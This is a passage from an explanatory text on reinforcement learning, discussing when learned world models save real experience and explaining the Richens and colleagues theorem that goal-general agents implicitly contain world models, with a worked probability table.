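A learned model most clearly saves experience when the environment's dynamics are simpler than good behaviour in it. The cart's rule has two constants, while a policy that reaches any target at any chosen time has to respond correctly to every combination of position, speed, target and time left. The reverse is true in *Freeway*, a game about crossing a road, where pressing "up" nearly all the time earns a respectable score but a model has to predict ten lanes of traffic. DreamerV3 scored 0 in *Freeway* on Atari 100k.

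A learned model also saves real experience when the reward keeps changing but the dynamics do not. Suppose fitting the cart's dynamics takes 10,000 steps and a model-free agent needs 5,000 steps for each new target. Compared with the model-free agent, the model takes 5,000 more steps for one target, the same number for two, and 90,000 fewer for twenty.

Whether a learned model is worth training often depends on how long a real step takes. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes about 14 hours to make a million steps, so an agent that learns in one million steps instead of ten million saves over five days of robot time. In the ANYmal simulator described earlier, which runs nearly 500,000 steps a second, the same saving is about 18 seconds. An extra hour spent training a model is therefore worthwhile for the robot, but in the simulator it takes far longer than the time it saves. If the simulator's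 source code is available, a coding agent may need fewer steps than either kind of learner, as it did in the DoorKey maze.

When an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, a model can't reduce the number of real steps, but it may help the agent learn more from them. Replay provides only the outcomes of recorded actions, while a model can also estimate the outcomes of other actions, at the risk described in the section on exploitation. Training inside its learned model nearly doubled Dreamer 4's success rate at obtaining an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, without any new play.

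People sometimes fit a model for reasons unrelated to saving experience, as in the ten-hero game study, where the model did not reduce the number of real games needed.

### Does a capable agent contain a model anyway?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained, because the transition probabilities can be estimated from its choices alone.

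In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose the can-collecting robot accepts any goal we give it, and we want to know the probability that its battery survives a search on low charge, which is actually 0.6. We ask it to make ten such searches, recharging or draining the battery in between as needed. At the start, it must choose whether to aim for the battery surviving at most k times or more than k times.

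| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | A perfect agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 83% | more than k |
| 5 | 37% | 63% | more than k |
| 6 | 62% | 38% | at most k |
| 7 | 83% | 17% | at most k |

The switch at k = 6 gives an estimated probability of 0.6, but with only ten searches, any probability from about 0.55 to 0.64 would produce the same choices. With 100 searches, the range shrinks to about 0.595 to 0.605.

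Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ: for every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. In the table, an agent with δ = 0.4 could pick either side at k = 6, because 38% is more than 0.6 × 62%, and its switching point becomes less exact. If P is the true probability and n the number of steps in the goals, the error in the extracted probability is at most

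√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.24 for n = 10, 0.07 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 1,000, so a more accurate model can be recovered from an agent that handles longer goals.

The theorem applies only if the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules do not change. The agent must also take goals as an input. This excludes a program trained only to win at Pong, so the theorem does not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that strong Pong players had poor models. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals. The theorem describes what an observer can work out from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent contains a simulator or plans.

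An agent that has to be competent at nearly everything in its environment must have learned from enough experience to determine the transition function. A narrower agent, such as a model-free policy for a single game, can save experience by never learning most of that function.
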